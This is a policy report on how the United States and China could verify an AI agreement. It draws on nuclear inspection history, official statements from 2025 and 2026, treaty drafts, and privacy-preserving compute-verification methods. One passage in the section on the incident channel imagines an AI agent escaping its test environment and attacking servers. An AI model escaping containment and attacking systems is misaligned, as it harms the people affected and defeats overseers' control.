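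*ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) reports 114 inspections in 2020 across a network of 77 sites, on a budget of about $5 million that the two countries share equally. The inspectors have regular jobs in their own countries' nuclear industries, so they understand the machinery. Feu Alvim argues that they also have a motive to be thorough, because nobody wants a neighbour to get the bomb.

The inspections came late in the reconciliation. The military governments signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and elected presidents later visited each other's enrichment plants. ABACC's directors told Dunlap that engineers came to trust each other before political leaders did. The two countries were also fairly evenly matched, since neither had a bomb and both could enrich uranium. Dunlap doubts that the model would work where only one rival has nuclear weapons. Mutual inspection suited rivals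 who were already reconciling, so its success is weaker evidence that it would work between rivals who still expect to fight.

It also did not end Brazil's secrecy. In 2004 Brazil would not let IAEA inspectors see all of the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende. (A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas.) Brazil said it was protecting a valuable design with magnetic bearings. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* also mentions persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding technology it had acquired covertly. That October, inspectors saw pipes and valves but not the other parts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

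The two sides then compromised. Brazil could keep the bearings in the plant's first section covered, and the agency added checks where uranium gas entered and left the machines. If Brazil had diverted any gas in between, the two amounts would not have matched.

Brazil and Argentina also declined the additional protocol, which would have given the agency access to more places. Squassoni and Fite explain that Brazil had joined the NPT in 1998 assuming it would face no further inspection duties, and saw new demands as rich countries changing the rules after others had agreed to them. An AI treaty would invite the same complaint, because its inspectors would have to ask for new kinds of access as chips and training methods changed.

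### Inspections by force and by payment

Iraq had little choice about accepting inspectors. After a coalition drove it out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament under inspection a condition of the ceasefire and kept an oil embargo in place until Iraq complied. The inspectors could go anywhere, and no other country had to open its own sites in return. Iraq obstructed them constantly, and once surrounded a team in a Baghdad car park for four days to get back documents about its nuclear programme. The inspectors still uncovered that programme and destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons.

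Governments lent many of these inspectors to the UN. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams to listen to the Iraqi military. The US government denied working with the inspectors to undermine the Iraqi government. But American and British aircraft had bombed Iraq in December 1998, just after the inspectors pulled out, and the targets included Saddam Hussein's security services, which the inspectors had studied for their role in hiding weapons. The Security Council replaced the inspectorate with one that employed its own staff, and Iraq kept it out until 2002.

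Iran agreed to one-sided inspections in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief. It accepted limits on enrichment, some monitoring for as long as 25 years, and a procedure to settle disputes over access to suspected sites within 24 days. The United States left the agreement in 2018 although, as Dunlap notes, Iran was complying. Iran withdrew the additional access in 2021. After the June 2025 bombing, it kept inspectors out of the damaged plants into 2026.

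In both countries, inspectors' access depended on outsiders keeping up pressure or payments. Nobody could apply such pressure to the United States or China, though the two together might try it on smaller states.

### Chips that report their location

The United States is already considering a one-sided check on AI. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from moving advanced American chips to China. Under the text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, the government would have a year to require that chips exported to a foreign country, or moved within one, carry a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Chips that stay in American data centres would not need one.

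One way to do this is to time a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it, signed with a secret key. Since no signal can travel faster than light,

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a server in Singapore. If the chip's reply to the server takes four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. Someone who extracted the chip's key could answer from Singapore while the chip was elsewhere.

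Supporters think such checks would let American companies sell chips to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that they would end up in China, NBC News reported. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that chips already transmit data on their temperature and power use, so adding location would be a small change. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the bill would make chips less secure, including for American allies.

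China reacted before Congress had passed anything. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any. Beijing may also have wanted to push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. Lawfare observed that in early 2026 Beijing was both approving and limiting imports of the advanced American chips that Washington had begun to allow.

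A buyer has reason to worry about a chip that reports to a foreign government, even if the chip has no backdoor. The message in the example reveals only a distance, but the buyer can't easily confirm that the chip sends nothing else or that its maker could never add a remote off switch.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026. It was still not law in mid-July, but its sponsors expected it to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. A treaty could make the same technology reciprocal by requiring it in both American and Chinese data centres and letting an international body send the messages. Chinese-made chips would then need the technology too.

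### Who would be inspected under a joint treaty

The United States and China could lead an AI treaty that required inspections in every other country but largely exempted the two of them. The NPT's exemption for nuclear-weapon states does little harm to verification, but a similar exemption would undermine a limit on AI training, because violations are most likely in the two leading countries.

A treaty with equal rules would reverse the pattern of 1986. Inspectors would spend most of their time in the United States and China, which have most of the large data centres. Countries without any would have almost nothing for them to inspect.

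Such a treaty could still be unequal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that states should be able to import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their AI regulation. This would give states a powerful incentive to get certified, because many steps in making the chips each depend on only one to three companies. But those companies are mostly in the United States and allied countries, so China might see the arrangement as another export control.

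In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI, an American institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, proposes a treaty that gives all members the same duties and denies advanced chips to non-members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five of the 15 seats on the treaty's council, but they would have no veto. A majority of the council could order a challenge inspection in the United States or China over that country's objection, which neither country is likely to welcome.

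China would also find an openly two-tier treaty awkward to defend. In a position paper submitted to the UN in July 2026, it opposed "technological monopolies and exclusive arrangements", according to a Chinese state newspaper (Tao and Sun, 2026, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*). However, China has been comfortable with its own privileges under the NPT.

Smaller states would want something in return for inspection, most obviously access to chips and models, and they would need to believe the access would last. Tao and Sun recount that on 12 June 2026 the American government moved to block people living outside the United States from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company suspended the models worldwide.

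### What equal rules cost each side

Reciprocal rules can still set back one party much more than the other. As an example with invented figures, suppose the United States leads China in AI and each accepts ten inspections a year from the other. On three of their ten visits, Chinese inspectors learn something that saves China two weeks of research each time, while American inspectors learn something equally useful on only one of theirs. The inspections then save China six weeks of research a year and the United States two.

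Secrecy has the opposite effect. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, but if China reveals less about its data centres and the chips inside them, the Americans will learn more from each visit. What the two countries give up might therefore be more equal than either government would admit. Each could still conclude that it was getting the worse deal, because it knows its own secrets far better than it knows what it would learn by inspecting the other.

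The parties could try to balance the burdens of inspection with unequal quotas, but governments often care about formal equality even when it makes little practical sense. In the test ban talks of the late 1970s, Moscow insisted that Britain host as many seismic stations as the Soviet Union. Gorbachev accepted equal inspection rights at Votkinsk and Magna, although inspectors could learn far more at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk. The equal rights made the concession easier to defend, but he accepted the greater exposure because he wanted the missile treaty.

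Hibbs found that most states without nuclear weapons cared more about the nuclear powers' duty to disarm than about unequal inspections, so reciprocity seems to matter less to smaller states than complaints about the NPT suggest. If that holds for AI, smaller states might accept closer inspection than the leaders face, provided the leaders kept to limits of their own. Washington and Beijing would each probably insist on at least equal inspection rights, because neither can force the other to open its data centres. Even with equal rights, they would still have to agree on how much inspectors could see, and the country that expected to lose more from each visit would press for narrower access on both sides.

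## What Washington and Beijing have said about checking AI agreements

During 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. They have not publicly described how either side could check that the other keeps these promises, or yet debated in public what inspectors could see. Their earlier statements are mostly about who should govern AI, so their views on inspectors can only be inferred from them.

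### American statements in 2025

Vice President JD Vance described the Trump administration's attitude to AI at an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. Vance was objecting to regulation, mainly European, and did not discuss inspection, but a government that resents European rules for its companies would presumably resent Chinese inspectors in their data centres more.

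On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which told federal agencies to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. Two of its recommendations bear on verification. The plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of hostile countries, the same one-sided check that the Chip Security Act would require. It also recommended keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of the infrastructure that supports American AI. If applied strictly, that rule would bar Chinese-made monitoring devices from American data centres, and perhaps jointly built devices with Chinese parts. The rule was meant to prevent sabotage and spying and was not written with treaties in mind, so a later agreement could make an exception.

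Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". This position is hard to reconcile with an AI version of the IAEA that could send inspectors into American laboratories. It is easier to reconcile with two countries inspecting each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, because no international body would be in charge. Kratsios did not address inspections of that kind.

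The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The system would use AI to verify compliance with a biological weapons treaty, not with an agreement about AI. The offer was still striking because the United States had rejected an inspection protocol for the same treaty in 2001. Trump did not explain how the system would work. If the software only searched trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a weapons programme, nobody would need to visit a laboratory. If it needed data from inside laboratories, the drug companies would have the same reasons to object as before. The proposal suggests some interest in verification without on-site visits, but it is weak evidence for anything more.

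### Chinese statements from 2023 to 2026

China's position is older and has changed less. On 18 October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which asks states to respect one another's sovereignty, opposes "exclusive groups" and supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. It also calls for AI technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. The initiative does not say who would do the reviewing, so review by a Chinese regulator would satisfy it as well as review by a foreign one.

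On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai. China published an action plan the same day. Its safety proposals were for a system to test and evaluate AI risks and for countries to share information about threats. The organisation was established a year later, and Tao and Sun report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement. Li had presented it as a body for cooperation, and an agency meant to spread the benefits of AI would need quite different powers and staff to carry out inspections.

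The position paper that China submitted to the UN in July 2026 is about cybersecurity as a whole, though it is sometimes described as a call for "equal AI sovereignty", a phrase from a newspaper headline. According to Tao and Sun, it asserts that countries have the right to choose their own path in developing AI and that nobody should force them to take sides. It also proposes a global standard and system for testing how much cybersecurity risk large AI models pose. These two ideas are in tension, because a state could cite its right to choose its own path when refusing a limit on training, while a global testing system would have to give somebody access to the models. China could reconcile them by having each country test its own models against the common standard, which would involve no foreign access.

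In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called on AI companies to slow down the most advanced development. *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the Chinese foreign ministry's first reaction. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper governance. Guo may have been responding less to the idea of slowing down than to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten American security.

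Guo was milder the next day. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he spoke of the need to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI from getting out of control, and said that no country or company could find solutions alone. He called the UN the main channel for governing AI and pointed to a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which Chinese authorities had released the day before. Guo did not say on either day whether China would slow down if others did. The calls had come from companies, and Washington had made no offer for him to respond to, so his remarks are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a formal American proposal.

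### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of how each government handles AI. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration. Asia Society says this was mainly because the channel relied on diplomats and White House officials rather than on institutions that could test AI models and had authority over them. That may be part of the reason, but the new administration had also made clear that it cared less about the subject.

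After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two sides described the AI part of the visit differently. China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI. Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research institute. Trump's comments suggested that the leaders had discussed little on AI beyond working together on safety standards. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". American officials used those words again that year, mostly about trade.

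Trump also said that when he raised Chinese cyberattacks, Xi brought up American ones. Trump added, "what they do, we do too". CSIS treats the remark as a surprising concession. It also helps explain why either country would worry about the other's inspectors, since each government assumes the other is already trying to break into its computers.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He told reporters that it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks,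 although Beijing has long wanted to reopen that issue.

The agreement came within the week, while Xi was on a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) devotes two sentences to the terms, which are a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House published the American version as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that this version describes the same two steps but adds that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese officials kept calling it artificial intelligence. The difference is trivial for a dialogue, but a treaty that limited training runs would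 need both sides to mean the same thing by its terms.

The leaders also agreed to a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But at the same summit Trump said he was reluctant to add new AI guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that he had turned down calls for cooperation despite the progress made with Xi. He was probably rejecting something more ambitious than the dialogue, such as coordinated limits, since Bessent was still preparing for the dialogue in November.

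In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The tone was considerably different from Vance's in Paris 21 months earlier, though Bessent also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

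It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counted a discussion during the September trade talks as the first AI dialogue, which explains why Xinhua called the November session the next round. On 8 October a journalist asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson Mao Ning told the journalist to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The talks were still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but a conversation about AI between the presidents would not be the same as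 a working session of officials.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview he said, more narrowly, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes both statements. An air defence system that fires at an incoming missile by itself would violate the first version but probably not the second, because one interception is hardly a major action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

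### What the other side could check

In an incident alert, a government reports on itself. If an AI agent at a laboratory in Hangzhou escaped its test environment and began attacking servers in Ohio, Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington which model was responsible and how to stop it, which would help both countries. But Beijing would decide whether the event was serious enough to report and how much to reveal, and Washington would have no right to inspect the laboratory. Berkowitz notes that the governments have not made clear which incidents would qualify or what an alert would contain.

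Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, while they were deadlocked over test ban inspections, and the Soviet Union did not admit American missile inspectors for another 25 years. A hotline is useful in a crisis, but nothing in that history suggests that it leads to inspections.

The Shenzhen understanding would be harder to check than a compute threshold. It limits how states use military AI, as Vaynman and Volpe suggested, but whether a human approves each strike depends on software settings and on what officers do under pressure. A foreign inspector could watch a weapon wait for approval, but its operators could change the setting the next day. Counting chips in a data centre would not help. The understanding may still have value as a shared norm, and each side has its own reasons not to let a machine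 start a war.

The table sets out the closest each text comes to verification.

| Text or agreement | Closest thing to verification | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese initiative, October 2023 | AI that people can review, monitor and trace | Not stated |
| American action plan, July 2025 | Location checks on advanced chips | The United States and its chip makers |
| Chinese action plan, July 2025 | A system for testing AI risks | Not stated |
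| Trump at the UN, September 2025 | AI-based verification of the biological weapons ban | Not stated |
| Chinese position paper, July 2026 | A global standard for testing models' cybersecurity risk | Not stated |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Alerts about AI incidents | Each government reports its own |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | None described | Not stated |

The two governments' positions are closest on testing. Bessent wants to exchange methods for evaluating models before release, and China wants a global standard for evaluating them. Both are especially worried about cyberattacks. Even with a common test, each country could run it on its own models and keep the results private, publish them, or let the other country watch. Only letting the other country watch would be verification, and neither Bessent nor the Chinese paper, as reported, proposes that.

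Washington does not always need permission to run such a test. Many Chinese developers publish their model weights, so American officials can download a model and examine it at home. This shows what the published model can do, but not how much computing went into it or what the developer has kept back. China can do this less often because the leading American companies keep their weights secret.

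The governments' principles differ more over the form of checking. Kratsios rejected control by international bodies, while Guo called the UN the main channel. The financial news site Yicai reported that Mao Ning, asked on 16 November about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries, said nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed and exclusive circles. Her statement closely echoes Xi's 2023 initiative. Taken literally, the two positions leave little room for any inspectorate, because Washington would object to a global one, and China's language and past conduct suggest that it would not favor a bilateral one.

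In practice China has been more flexible. It entered a two-country dialogue with its main rival, the United States, and on 28 September Guo said China was ready to continue, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language service. The talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, grew out of trade negotiations rather than arms control. Trade negotiators are an unusual choice for designing inspections, but this may be less of a handicap than it looks, because China let American officials read its companies' audit files in 2022 under a deal between financial regulators.

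### Domestic review under the September accord

Three days after the Washington summit results came out, Trump signed an agreement with the heads of several American AI companies. Wang and Hu (2026) say in *白宫与美AI巨头签协议 涉及内外部审查*, a short Xinhua report, that he posted the document on social media on 29 September and that American media described it as covering "internal and external review" of AI technology. The Star describes it as a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large companies.

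"External" here presumably means outside the company, not outside the country. An American reviewer who finds a dangerous flaw reports it to Americans, and any leaked secrets stay in the United States, whereas a Chinese inspector would report to a rival government. The accord therefore spares companies most of the risk that makes foreign inspection hard to accept. But it gives Beijing no assurance, because China would have to rely on American reviewers to confirm that American companies were keeping to a limit, when both the reviewers and the companies might gain from breaking it.

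The accord added to an executive order from June 2026, which Asia Society describes in detail. Under the order, developers of the most capable models may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, so that security agencies can measure how well the models carry out cyberattacks. This access is also voluntary. The agencies keep their benchmark classified, because publishing the level of capability that worries them could reveal what American hackers can do. Bessent will find it awkward to exchange best practices with China when some of the best American ones are secret. Since April 2024, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting, so some of the most thorough official tests of American AI are closed to foreign inspectors.

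According to Asia Society, neither government has an institution with both the skill to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. American rules are voluntary, but since August 2023 China has required companies offering generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment if their services could sway public opinion. The Chinese rules largely govern what a chatbot may say, however, and responsibility for more serious risks is spread across many agencies.

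Domestic review matters for a treaty because international inspectors usually check a national system, as the IAEA does with nuclear accounts, rather than build their own. Suppose American reviewers had recorded all 40 large training runs in a year. Treaty inspectors could then pick five and check them closely. Without that record, they would have to work out the number of runs from power bills and network logs. A voluntary scheme is a weak basis for this because the company most likely to break a limit can decline to take part. Congress could make review compulsory, which would help a future inspectorate even if nobody in Washington intended that.

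### Why silence tells so little

None of these statements, as published or reported, is for or against foreign inspectors in AI facilities. An official may well have taken a position elsewhere, in a hearing or a closed meeting.

Silence from Washington and Beijing gives inspectors no legal right of access, because neither government takes on an obligation to admit them by failing to object. It is also almost no help in predicting what either government would do if asked, since a willing government and an unwilling one would both have good reasons to keep quiet.

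A government willing to accept inspections would not want to say so before the other side had offered something in return. Refusing inspections before anyone had asked for them would gain an unwilling government little and make it look as if it had something to hide. There is also no agreed limit yet for inspectors to check, and China objects in principle to designing verification measures apart from a specific treaty.

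Some invented numbers show how little an observer should learn. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a government would accept inspectors on reasonable terms. If a willing government would stay silent 90 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 85 per cent, then hearing nothing raises that chance to

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.85) ≈ 0.31.

An explicit statement would be better evidence of what inspection a government would accept, but perhaps not much better, since Washington backed away from its own 1987 inspection proposal within months.

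Washington and Beijing may have to decide how much inspection to accept when they use the incident channel, before any treaty requires it. If an American model damaged Chinese hospitals or power stations, Beijing would probably want more than Washington's account of what had gone wrong. It might ask for the model's activity logs, or for Chinese engineers to speak to the American ones. Washington would then have to decide how much to show, knowing that Beijing could cite that decision as a precedent the next time a Chinese model was at fault.

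## Ways to make AI inspections less intrusive

At Votkinsk, American inspectors checked for banned missiles without entering the factory. Researchers are now looking for ways to check data centres while revealing just as little. Shih and colleagues sort the possibilities into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which roughly means checks by people, by mathematical proof and by equipment built into or around the data centre. Of the three, checks by people could start soonest but would reveal the most.

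### What the most demanding draft would expose

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains the full text of a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty relies heavily on inspectors. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

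To get permission for a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse, so each country could block runs in the other. The coalition's technical body could also demand copies of the model during and after training.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. Governments would register the chips' locations and serial numbers and update the list at least every 90 days. Inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor the sites continuously, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the technical body could not verify. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers and might place auditors inside former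 AI companies.

The draft includes some managed access. Developers could require inspectors to read code and data on site, with a log of what they opened, and inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. However, the technical body would have to pass everything it learned about compliance to Washington and Beijing, unfiltered. Another article of the draft bars any country from accessing a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. It is hard to see how both rules could apply to a model the technical body had copied.

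The ban would make this exposure easier to accept, as the INF Treaty's ban did. The inspected training runs would be far smaller than today's largest and could use only methods on an approved list, so they would contain few valuable secrets. But companies could keep running the powerful models they trained before the treaty, and the weights of those models would be in the same data centres as the inspectors.

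Under one MIRI draft, each country would accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year and would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to agree to each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Neither the Chemical Weapons Convention nor MIRI's other draft gives the accused state that power.

Military and intelligence data centres could also have more automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues hope this would make the treaty more acceptable, but inspectors would then have the least physical access to the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

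China would have to let American inspectors work permanently in its data centres, although no arms control treaty in force lets them into the country. The United States would have to admit Chinese inspectors and, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, give up its lead in AI. They also acknowledge that inspections might leak secrets and that neither government is currently willing to sign such an agreement.

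### Using physical access in place of technology

The draft requires so much access partly because the alternatives are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. For example, inspectors would not need to visit a chip that could securely report its own location. Until such chips exist, they can count the chips in a building and install cameras to make sure none leave.

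An agreement could therefore start soon if governments wanted it badly enough. But the host would have to let foreign inspectors into its buildings, and both countries have resisted inspectors more than instruments. Sending the inspectors home once better equipment arrived would not erase what they had already learned.

It is unclear how long the substitution would have to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that secure monitoring features for chips would take two to five years to develop, and think engineers could then add them to existing chips in one or two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider simpler checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. They think some of these checks could be in place within about a year and could later support an international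 agreement.

### Checking one claim in two ways

The imagined data centre from the start of this report has 100,000 chips and could reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Its operator wants to show that no training run above the threshold took place there in the past 90 days.

In a physical inspection, inspectors first count the chips. The count shows that the site could have performed about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, enough for three forbidden runs. The operator therefore has to account for what the chips were doing, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The operator lists every job, and inspectors check the list until too little unexplained time remains for a violation. Here, the operator must account for at least 68 per cent of the site's capacity. If ten such sites could share a training run, the figure rises to about 97 per cent of their combined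 capacity.

Inspectors could check the list by reading the developer's code, data and logs, but this would reveal the developer's methods. A privacy-preserving method would try to check the list without showing inspectors any of this material. As Lawfare explains, one side runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right code ran on the right data.

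*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes how such a system might work. Governments would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could trust with secret computations.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes equipment for the first part. Taps on every cable into and out of the cluster would compute a hash of the traffic, a short string that works like a fingerprint. If anyone alters the data, the hash no longer matches, but nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the hash. Inspectors would keep only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

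Later, the inspectors would pick some of the hashes, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator sent different data, its hashes would not match. The facility could re-run the declared job and report whether it produced the recorded output.

A few samples can be enough. If the operator had hidden a forbidden run behind false entries, those entries would cover almost a third of the 90 days. Twelve samples chosen at random would have a 99 per cent chance of hitting at least one. If the run was spread over ten sites, inspectors would need about 140 samples in all. (This assumes that every false entry fails when the facility re-runs it.)

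Another option is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text answers to users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code.

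| Method | What the other side learns | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Size and quality of the site's computing power | What the chips are doing | Usable now |
| Reading logs, code and data | Training methods, schedules and perhaps the model's purpose | Doctored records | Usable now |
| Slowing connections between groups of chips | Number and layout of chips | Training methods that exchange little data | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
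| Hashing traffic and re-running samples | Amount and timing of traffic, and whether samples match | Results that someone carries out on a disk | Early pilots |
| Secure processors attached to chips | Agreed answers only, if the processor works as intended | Flaws in the processor | Under two years' work, by Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate |

None of these methods can check chips at a site inspectors do not know about. The privacy-preserving check would still need cameras or guards, because taps on the cables cannot stop someone from walking out with a disk. Like the inspectors at Votkinsk, these guards would only need to watch the exits.

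Engineers have begun to build some of the equipment. Amodo is building a pilot that taps the network of a single rack of Nvidia chips and re-runs the rack's work, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies stand to gain if the field succeeds, and a rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not verify rules on data centre computing in 2025 but could after five years of serious effort.

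### Letting the host check what leaves

Managed access under the chemical weapons rules mainly controls what inspectors see. For AI, the host also needs to control what they record. Daley calls the remedy "filterability", meaning that the host can verify what the monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed.

The two sides would specify beforehand what each instrument could reveal besides whether the host was complying. They would test how much information leaked when inspectors asked many questions or combined the answers with other data. They would also limit how long anyone could keep the records and give the host evidence it could audit.

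A monitoring instrument could sign its messages without encrypting them. The signature would show inspectors that nobody had altered a message, and the host could read every message before it left the building. But messages that are harmless individually may be revealing together. Even if a secure facility reported only "match" or "no match", the number and timing of its reports could show when a developer was busy.

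Daley points to research that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but doing the same for a whole treaty would be much harder. The host also cannot control what the other side's intelligence agencies already know, which they could combine with the inspectors' findings.

Checks of this kind have drawn some interest in China. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls on scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to develop independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong also thinks it is naive to expect verification to take politics out of technology. These are one scholar's views and not a government position.

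### Who would do the inspecting

Past treaties offer some guidance on who the inspectors might be. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to study 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International institutions supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases in treaties with many members. In treaties between two countries, they did so in 5 per cent of cases, and the parties nearly always inspected each other.

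These institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. But all ten promises not to interfere with satellites and other national technical means were in two-party treaties. The study counted provisions in treaty texts, so it shows what governments agreed to, not which inspectors caught more cheating.

On this pattern, an agreement between the United States and China would use the two countries' own inspectors, while an international body would probably rely more on instruments. Beijing is likely to resist inspections by the two countries, and Washington is likely to resist an international body. Scher and colleagues try to satisfy both governments by proposing a joint technical body alongside separate American and Chinese verification efforts.

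Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new international organisation that would continuously monitor data such as electricity use and chip exports, and send inspectors to investigate anomalies or make routine visits to the most important sites. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. This might suit China, which has objected to inspections based on a rival's suspicions. The two sides would still have to agree on the trigger, and one that was too sensitive would lead to inspections of sites that had broken no rules.

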